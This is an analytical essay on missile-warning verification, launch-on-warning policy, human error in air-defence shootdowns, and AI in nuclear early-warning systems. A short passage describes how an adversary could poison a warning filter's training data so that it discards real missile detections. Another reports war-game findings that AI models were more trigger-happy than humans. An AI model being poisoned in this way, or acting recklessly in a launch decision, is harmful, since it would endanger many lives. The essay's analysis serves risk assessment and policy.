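Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100 for a particular week. At 98 alarms a year, there would be about two that week, so the odds that each one is real start at roughly 1 to 190. One check with a likelihood ratio of 95 raises those odds to about 1 to 2. The alarm is still twice as likely to be false as real, yet the rule Blair describes would allow high confidence that it is real. Intelligence about the crisis belongs in the calculation, but it raises the odds for every alarm that week, so it doesn't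 help distinguish a real alarm from a false one.

Officials had raised related objections for years. Paul Nitze, who had held senior defence posts, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, according to the National Security Archive. In October 1979 Odom urged the government to remove launch under attack from the war plan. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The first explosions might also destroy American missiles that arrived later.

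Harold Brown's Pentagon defended the option of launching before incoming warheads landed as a way "to strengthen deterrence". Brown first supported launching only land-based missiles, but SAC persuaded him that its objectives required bombers and submarine missiles as well. This weakened the argument that the option was meant only to save vulnerable missiles, since submarines at sea did not need to fire before the warheads landed.

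Present-day defenders of launching on warning still rely mainly on deterrence. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, argues that an attacker who thinks the United States might launch in time has to consider that thousands of warheads could hit empty silos. He also lists safeguards, including manual locks and each launch centre's ability to send an order blocking a launch. Von Hippel (2024) replies in *The Author Responds* that these safeguards mostly prevent unauthorised launches and would not help if the President gave a valid order because of a false alarm.

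Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, thinks critics exaggerate that danger. He cites Hart and Goldwater's finding that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, and says nobody he has met in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knows of one since. He adds that the United States would almost certainly ride out anything short of a massive strike, because its forces allow it to wait.

This is good evidence that checking usually works. But if American forces can always wait, the country gives up little by promising to wait. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review similarly said that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but "does not rely" on it for a credible response. The remaining argument for keeping that ability is that an enemy cannot be sure what the President would do.

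Von Hippel doubts that this uncertainty adds to deterrence, because an enemy undeterred by 1,000 submarine warheads would not be deterred by the silo missiles either. He thinks the option really exists because Strategic Command wants to cover every target. General George Lee Butler, who led the command from 1992 to 1994, partly supported this view in 1998. He said planners could not guarantee destroying 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces if the President waited, so they built a process that "powerfully biased" him towards launching early.

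The inequality for a single alarm cannot settle this dispute because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed, while Costlow argues that a policy of waiting would raise it. If waiting reduces the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by *r* and raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by *d*, and the two wars would be equally bad, then waiting is better when *r* is greater than *d*.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9% a year covers launches by either country. If half the risk is American, waiting could remove about 0.45% a year. It would then be the worse policy only if it added more than about one in 200 to the yearly chance of an attack. At the bottom of their range, an increase of one in 10,000 would be enough to make waiting worse. Neither side has a good estimate of *d*, but an increase as large as one in 200 seems implausible with so many warheads at sea.

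### Waiting for an explosion

Phillips's proposal to wait for detonation reports would change only standing orders. During an alarm, officers could still prepare missiles for launch and put the President in touch with the head of Strategic Command, but nobody could fire until a detonation was reported. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning* calls this policy Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation, and suggests that officers could accept it because they do not want an accidental war either.

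Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, describes a version in which the final order would go out if sensors reported an explosion at the predicted time of arrival. Missiles could probably leave within a minute of the first explosion. If no explosion came, crews would reverse their preparations.

Waiting for explosion sensors to confirm a missile alarm would be a very strong check, because a false alarm would lead to a launch only if the sensors also falsely reported an explosion at the predicted time. Requiring the location to match as well would make such a coincidence even less likely. In the 1965 blackout, for example, two bomb alarms turned red, but no radar had predicted an impact in either city.

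Phillips supports the proposal with an example of how small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal error were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. He chose the 1% for illustration, so the 26% does not measure how dangerous the Cold War was.

His proposal is also easier to adopt than *de-alerting*, which means physically changing weapons so that crews need longer to launch them, for instance by removing parts or piling earth on silo lids. Each government would want to confirm that the other had de-alerted its weapons too, and in a crisis both might race to make their missiles ready again. His rule against launching before an explosion leaves the missiles as they are, and one country could adopt it alone.

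The main objection is that launching within a minute of the first explosion depends on someone with authority still being alive and the order getting through. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to solve this problem.

However, an attacker would have difficulty timing the strikes. If Russia fired its submarine and land-based missiles at the same time, the first explosions could come about fifteen minutes before the land-based missiles reached the American silos, giving the United States time to confirm the attack and launch. For both sets of missiles to arrive together, Russia would have to fire the land-based missiles first, which would give the United States a longer warning from its satellites.

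Waiting would not prevent every mistake, because a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb would also cause a real explosion. A single armed missile launched by accident could pass every check, including this one. In that case, a leader who fired within a minute would be acting too soon, and Montoya and Kemp's calculation suggests that he would have time to investigate further.

The United States would also have to decide whether to announce the rule. A secret order would leave an enemy uncertain whether its warheads would hit empty silos, which preserves the deterrent effect Costlow values. But it would lose the benefit Schelling saw in an opponent knowing that the other side can wait. A public order could reassure Moscow only if Russian leaders believed it, and they could not confirm it by inspecting the missiles, which would be as ready to launch as before.

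## When the human check fails

The calculations above assumed that a human check passes 95% of real attacks and stops 99% of false alarms. People can do much worse, even when they have the right evidence.

No false missile alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so the best-documented failures come from air defence. Air defence crews also have to decide quickly whether an object on a radar display is attacking them. Some of their mistakes have killed people, and official investigators have reconstructed what the crews saw and how long they had to decide.

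### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with weapons control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the data on the ship's tapes.

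The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder, a radio that automatically replies with an identifying code. He received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and he announced an F-14. The airliner had not sent that code. His equipment followed a moving aircraft only if he adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

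A second sailor then reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards them. The tapes show that it was climbing, and his own screen would have shown that too. The investigators' medical experts suggested *scenario fulfilment* as an explanation, in which someone convinced that an attack is coming misperceives information that doesn't fit that belief.

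Captain Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, so he relied on his best air-defence officer to evaluate such reports. He had moved this officer to the seat beside him when he changed the ship's battle organisation for the Gulf. The officer's console showed the altitude, but he didn't look at it. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the men reporting it, and he told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending. The move had also left an inexperienced officer in another air-defence post, and General George Crist, the regional commander, thought this removed a double check.

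The false report therefore passed through two more people, neither of whom compared it with the radar. It also reached the public when Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from a fighter. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

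Crist thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Both men approved of the decision to fire. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude would not have saved the airliner, and probably only an answer on the radio would have. Local instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

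The crew also had reason to fear missing an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. Under the new rules that followed, commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, but a captain in the Gulf after the Stark attack could expect to be blamed more for inaction.

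The same paper states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew of the Vincennes rejected the identification. Crowe's review contradicts this, since he wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. But Aegis did have the right altitude, and the officers believed a spoken report instead, so their mistake was too much trust in one another, not in the computer.

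### Two Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had seen a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew complied with their rules of engagement.

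Patriot's computer chose the symbol based on the object's flight path and other features. Its programmers had set very broad criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its transponder had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew could see that the aircraft had not answered, but this gave them no separate evidence because the computer had already used it to choose the symbol.

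Other evidence existed, but the battery could not easily get it. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to radio their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew could have waited to fire, and the British board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

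That training made more sense for the war Patriot's designers had expected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, even a rare transponder fault would eventually leave a friendly aircraft unable to respond. If a transponder failed on one sortie in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would have given no answer, more than four for every missile engaged.

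After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the check failed. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a "second look" before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display, and a battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or had never known, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. The interceptor flew towards the false target until its own seeker found a US Navy F-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

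An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army had instead reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, and its own investigators later criticised the training for "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

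Hawley concludes that an automated system is in practice fully automatic if its crew lacks the training to question it. He doubts that more training alone would solve this, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. A general who asked for his help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

The Air Force then went to the other extreme, taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. If it had, the restriction could have done serious harm, because Patriot had been good at stopping them. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable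 success.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

A person caused the false alarm in Hawaii, and no sensor was involved. During a missile attack drill at the state's emergency management agency, a supervisor played a recorded script. According to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), one employee thought the emergency was real, while other workers understood it was an exercise. At 8:07 a.m. the employee sent a warning to phones and broadcasters across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill.

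The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, was at first unsure whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or sent the message by accident. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that he had failed "to hear and/or properly understand" that it was a test. The FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in exercises.

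Anyone else in the room could have corrected him, but he did not need their agreement to send the alert. The agency has since required two people to approve each test and each live alert. That rule would probably have stopped the alert that day, because his colleagues knew about the exercise. It would help much less if both people had misheard the recording.

Lisa Fowlkes, head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) that the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency quickly realised its mistake. It still took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018* dates the first official announcement on social media to 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes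 to reach Hawaii, so anyone who relied on the alert system got the correction well after the missile would have hit.

The delay occurred because the state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, according to Next TV's *FCC*, a news report on the preliminary findings. A correction also needs checking, because a mistaken all-clear during a real attack would bring people out of shelter, but staff can write the message and agree on the procedure beforehand.

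### What the experiments measured

Inquiries cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often people accept wrong advice. Psychologists have tried to measure this since the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without an adequate check. In simulated flights, their volunteers missed problems that an automated aid had failed to report (errors of *omission*) and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of *commission*).

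A review from 2016 by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This can cancel part of the benefit of a better machine. The chance that an error gets past both machine and person is

P(undetected error) = P(machine wrong) × P(person accepts | machine wrong)

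Suppose engineers cut a machine's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and its operators come to trust it so much that they accept 50% of its errors instead of 10%. Undetected errors fall only by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, even though the machine makes a tenth as many errors as before.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested the idea on a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

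Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators more prone to automation bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

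| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted, with 95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| Changed answer when the source was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also gave more weight to a source with more testing behind it, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. (The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9% are lower because they count every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

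After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 61% lower than a civilian's. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 19% to 81% lower, and the cadets made only 20 such errors.

The civilians' practice score of 52% was hardly better than chance, since there were only two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment only partly accounts for this, because five practice rounds measure a person's skill very roughly.

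The paper also reports "algorithm aversion", meaning the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is hard to use because the counts appear to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

### From volunteers to warning crews

The experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

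A warning officer's job also differs from the volunteers' task. He has colleagues, a telephone and years of practice with his equipment, which should help. But he may be tired, frightened and at the end of a long, uneventful shift, and no survey reproduces that. He may also have no picture to examine, whereas the volunteers could see the right answer in theirs if they looked carefully.

The experiment measured only errors of commission. The cadets' results can't be used to estimate how often an officer would make an error of omission, such as failing to notice a real attack when the screen is clear.

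It seems safe to assume that some people checking nuclear alerts would drop a correct judgement when a machine contradicted them, and that the rate would vary between groups, but the measured percentages should not go into a model of nuclear risk. Training does not necessarily make people sceptical of a machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, and its training included trusting the computer.

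### Dismissing a true alarm

Officers who have seen hundreds of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously and dismiss a real one, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. Fowlkes worried about this after the false missile alert in Hawaii and said that the "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts. There is no example from nuclear warning because there has been no attack to miss.

An officer should begin by assuming that an alarm is probably false, since the earlier example had 98,000 false alarms for every real one. He goes wrong if he then stops looking for evidence that it is real. This error would not be visible in his record, because an officer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98,000 times, on average, before missing a real one.

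Fatigue can make a check look better while causing it to miss more real attacks. Suppose a tired crew passes 60% of real attacks instead of 95%, and 0.5% of false alarms instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio rises from 95 to 120 and half as many false alarms reach senior officers, but the crew rejects 40% of real attacks instead of 5%.

One remedy is to send doubtful alarms only to people who can act on them. The FCC took this approach with public alerts. Phone companies once sent them to whole counties, and the FCC ordered the companies to keep alerts within a tenth of a mile of the affected area. Fowlkes expected people to take alerts more seriously if they received only relevant ones. Similarly, a missile warning system can have a few officers examine an odd signal before bomber crews run to their aircraft, although those officers still see every false alarm.

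### What a check needs in order to be useful

A person checking a machine needs evidence that the machine has not already used, and needs to be able to get it easily. The adviser on the Vincennes had such evidence within reach and ignored it, so access alone isn't enough. Crowe recommended showing on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to switch between screens. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly suggests that the best designs prompt users to verify the machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

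An important check needs enough time, and whoever makes it should have no other job while it lasts. Rogers nominally had four minutes but spent most of them on the gunboats. The time available also depends on how well a state's nuclear weapons can survive an attack. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

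Authority to refuse depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who is confused or distracted in effect approves the shot. For an irreversible step such as a missile launch, doing nothing should mean no launch. Officers also have to be able to refuse without ruining their careers. Blair says that after the most frightening American false alarms, superiors punished officers for taking too long to dismiss them. Officers who expect such punishment will learn to decide before they have checked.

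Crews also need practice in which the right answer is to refuse. Hawley recommends training them on "tough cases" so that they learn when to trust the system. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script. Drills therefore have to mix unfamiliar faults with realistic attacks, or crews will learn that every drill is a false alarm.

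Such drills could also replace the guessed success rates with measured ones, but it would take about 300 drills without a mistake to be reasonably confident that a crew catches more than 99% of false alarms. A crew that misses 1% still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Each drill would also need safeguards to keep it from causing a false alarm, as the exercise in Hawaii did.

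## How much authority automated systems have

A warning crew can question only what its equipment shows it, and machines have already made several choices about an alarm before it reaches the screen. A person is *in the loop* if a weapon cannot engage a target until that person selects and authorises it. The US Defense Department adopted this definition in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A person *on the loop* can stop an action but doesn't have to approve it. Both terms suit a single action, such as firing a Patriot interceptor, but a missile alarm goes through about seven steps, and people may have complete control over some and almost none over others.

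### From the sensor to the launch order

The table describes the American system, as far as official statements and published accounts reveal it.

| Step | What machines do now | What is planned or proposed | What a person can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Satellites sense heat and radars time echoes | Hundreds more satellites in low orbits | Officers can distrust a detection but cannot see what the sensors missed |
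| Filtering | Software discards signals that don't look like missiles | Software that learns to recognise false tracks | Almost nothing, unless the system keeps the discarded signals |
| Combining | Computers merge data from several sensors | AI that also merges video, imagery and intelligence reports | Officers can check a sensor's own data if they have a direct line to it |
| Assessing | Displays show tracks and predicted impacts | Alerts with a confidence score | NORAD's commander can judge that there is no attack |
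| Advising | Officers brief the President from prepared options | Some advocates suggest menus of responses drawn up by algorithms | The President can reject every option |
| Deciding | Nothing, by every public account | No government has announced a change | The President can decline to launch |
| Transmitting | Equipment encodes and carries the order | AI to help protect the networks from cyberattack | Crews can reject an order that fails authentication |

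GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites, partly to track hypersonic weapons, which current satellites can't easily detect. Having more views of the same event should make it easier to recognise a fault in one satellite. But the network will also produce far more data than officers could look through, so software has to select what they see.

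It is hard to tell how much of this software already uses AI. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes him in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". They said the Pentagon was focusing its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but was also adding AI to the cybersecurity of the nuclear command network.

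Both descriptions could be accurate. Correll was talking about analysing "vast data streams", which might not include missile warnings. Neither statement shows whether AI now filters or assesses missile alarms.

### Filtering decides what people see

Every warning system has to filter, because no crew could examine every source of heat that an infrared satellite picks up.

In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The software uses data such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi wrote in November 2026 that the software could help operators "if successful".

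An officer can reject a false alarm that the filter lets through, but can't rescue a real attack that the filter discards:

P(attack recognised) = P(filter passes it) × P(officer accepts it | filter passes it)

If the filter passes 99% of real attacks and the officer accepts 95% of those, together they recognise about 94%. Better training can raise the officer's rate, but even a perfect officer can't bring the total above 99%. The officer also wouldn't know that the filter had discarded a real attack, because the screen would look the same as if there had been no attack.

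A filter may also save work without making the system more reliable. For example, officers who review 98 possible threats a year, the figure given earlier, might wrongly accept one. If a new filter removes 88 easy false alarms that the officers would have rejected anyway, they see only ten alarms a year but still accept the same false one. Their error rate rises from about 1% to 10% without any change in their skill, and they get much less practice.

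The filter would add reliability if it caught false alarms that fool the officers. To do that, it has to use evidence they don't use, or use the same evidence better. A crew that already checks speed and altitude gains little from software that checks them in the same way.

An adversary would also have a reason to attack the filter. Kimball lists *data poisoning*, deliberate tampering with the data a system learns from, among the risks of AI in nuclear operations. By tampering with the filter's training data, an enemy might teach it to discard detections of a particular kind of missile. If the tampering caused false alarms instead, officers could at least investigate them.

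The obvious precaution is to store the signals the filter rejects and have someone examine a sample. Testers can also insert simulated missiles and count how many the filter lets through, provided they keep the tests off the live displays. That would measure how well the filter handles missiles the testers had thought of, but not an unfamiliar weapon.

### Combining the sources and scoring the result

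In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that could combine and assess data on missile threats from satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, asks for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts should carry confidence scores and support people in the loop, people on the loop or "automated workflows".

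Companies had until 24 September to respond to this request, which is for a prototype, not a working system. It doesn't mention nuclear warning, but the United States uses many of the same satellites and radars for both nuclear warning and missile defence, so software developed for one could easily end up being used for the other.

AI already has a large part in plans for missile defence. *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) describes Pentagon slides that gave AI a central role in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, including faster detection and tracking. In July 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian for a similar purpose, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026). Automation is easier to justify in defence because the machine would fire an interceptor rather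 than a nuclear missile. But the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq show that even a defensive shot can kill people when the target is misidentified.

The Defense Innovation Unit requires the software to provide "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance", which would help a human verifier a great deal because an officer should be able to find out where each piece of evidence came from. If a satellite alert, an intelligence report and a computer assessment all depended on the same satellite, the officer could see that they were one piece of evidence and not three. In November 1979 that information might have led officers straight to the simulation, but only if the software had recorded the origin correctly, since test data labelled as live would still have looked genuine.

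The confidence score could easily mislead. Suppose engineers train the software on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives an alert a score of 99%. In the training set, that score means odds of 99 to 1 that the alert is an attack. But the earlier peacetime example had 98,000 false alarms for every real attack. The same evidence would then give odds of 99 to 98,000, or roughly a 0.1% chance that the attack is real.

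Engineers could correct the score for how rare attacks are, but someone would have to choose the starting odds of an attack and decide how much to raise them in a crisis. That is a political judgement, and officials who are following the crisis are better placed to make it than programmers who set a number years before. The software would be safer if it reported how strongly the sensor data point to an attack and left the starting odds to people.

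### Would AI have caught the earlier false alarms?

Agahi makes a moderate case for using AI to help the people who check alarms. The AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, combine the result with other evidence, and look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. This would leave the decision with people but give them better reasons to dismiss a false alarm.

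Of the past alarms, software like Northrop Grumman's would probably have helped most with the one on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. The object's speed and altitude should have looked wrong for a missile, and a modern computer could have compared its path with the catalogue of objects in orbit.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is a less certain case. The heat of a real launch changes from second to second, and reflected sunlight might not have matched that pattern. But if the sun, satellite and missile fields had never aligned that way before, the software would have had no example to learn from.

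In June 1980 the sensor readings were normal and the faulty chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results, so a program searching the readings for a malfunction would have found none. NORAD's engineers later wrote a much simpler program that caught this kind of fault by comparing each outgoing message with its source. In November 1979 the simulation imitated both satellites and radars, so AI that received only the combined data might well have classified the attack as real. In 1995 the Russian radar crew detected a real rocket, launched from Norway, and needed the launch notice more than a better classifier.

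AI seems likely to help with strange objects and light. It would help less with faults in a country's own computers, which caused the largest American false alarms. Like the officers, it would need separate access to the raw data to catch those faults.

Automation could still give leaders more time. In the earlier example based on Barrett and colleagues' model, giving officers six minutes instead of four would cut the share of false alarms left unresolved from about 14% to about 5%. But this benefit depends on using the extra minutes for checking, and a government that got its assessments sooner might plan to launch sooner instead.

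### Proposals to automate the response

In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued for giving automated systems much more authority. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose a response from decisions made in advance and direct the forces to carry it out. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between detection and impact, perhaps so much that a President could no longer respond. "Dead Hand" is the popular name for Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for sending launch orders.

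Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea that year. He strongly supported military AI, except in nuclear command and control. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, discussed the question more recently in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The programme's summary says that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command, "but Russia does". That distinction makes some sense if Russian leaders have less warning and more reason to fear losing their forces, but an automated Russian system could still attack by mistake.

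The proposal also treats a shortage of time as a reason to decide faster, whereas Schelling wanted forces that could survive a delay, as American submarines now can. Automation would mainly help if an attack destroyed the command network. Presidents once allowed senior officers to act on their own in that case. This had its own risks, but an officer could still wait or ask questions.

An automated response would also have to be extremely reliable. False reports of a large attack appeared about twice a year in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, a machine that accepted 1% of them would launch by mistake about once every 50 years. To launch by mistake only once in 10,000 years, it could accept only one false report in 20,000. Testers would need to see it reject about 60,000 realistic false alarms in a row to be reasonably confident of that. Nearly all of these would have to be simulations, which would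 contain only the faults their designers had imagined. No human crew has demonstrated such reliability either, but a crew's mistake can lead to a launch only if the President orders one.

The best argument for automation is deterrence, because an enemy might hope that a President would hesitate to retaliate but could not expect a machine to. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Michael Horowitz and others that found that nuclear threats backed by automation may be more credible because they reduce human control. If so, that reduced control also makes a false alarm harder to stop. The government would have to decide whether a small gain in credibility was worth that risk when its submarines already make retaliation very likely.

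Payne's own study is about machines that make a leader's decisions. Earlier writers had to theorise about how AI would reason in a nuclear crisis, so he put advanced models into simulated crises and observed what they chose. He calls their reasoning sophisticated in his subtitle, but according to ChinaTalk's summary, AI systems in war games have been "more trigger-happy than humans". Such results are a good reason to keep these models away from launch decisions.

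Crisis games reveal much less about how well a model would verify an alert than about how it would respond to an opponent. A player has to choose a response to the opponent's moves, whereas a warning officer has to work out from sensor data that may be wrong whether the opponent has done anything at all. A model could be reckless in a crisis game and very good at verification, or the reverse. To test it as a verifier, an experimenter would have to give it real and false alarms and measure how many of each it accepted.

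### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed government publicly supports letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. These governments' commitments differ in how much of the work leading up to that decision they cover. The Arms Control Association has collected the text of the commitments.

| Commitment | Wording | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | government policy |
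| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | political statement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a person in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions | executive policy, which a later President can replace |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | political statement |
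| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions | statute, but worded as a statement of policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | government policy |
| Russian report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | government statement, in translation |

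The most important word for verification is "informing". Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while letting software filter, combine and assess every alarm, as long as a leader gave the final order. The clause in the American statute covers how the military carries out the President's decision, but not how he learns of an attack.

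The Nuclear Posture Review and the joint paper go further because they cover actions "critical" to informing the President, which an alarm plainly does. But software already discards signals before any person sees them. Either the United States doesn't consider this filtering critical, or it doesn't fully meet its own commitment. The first seems more likely, and it leaves the government to decide which other steps are critical.

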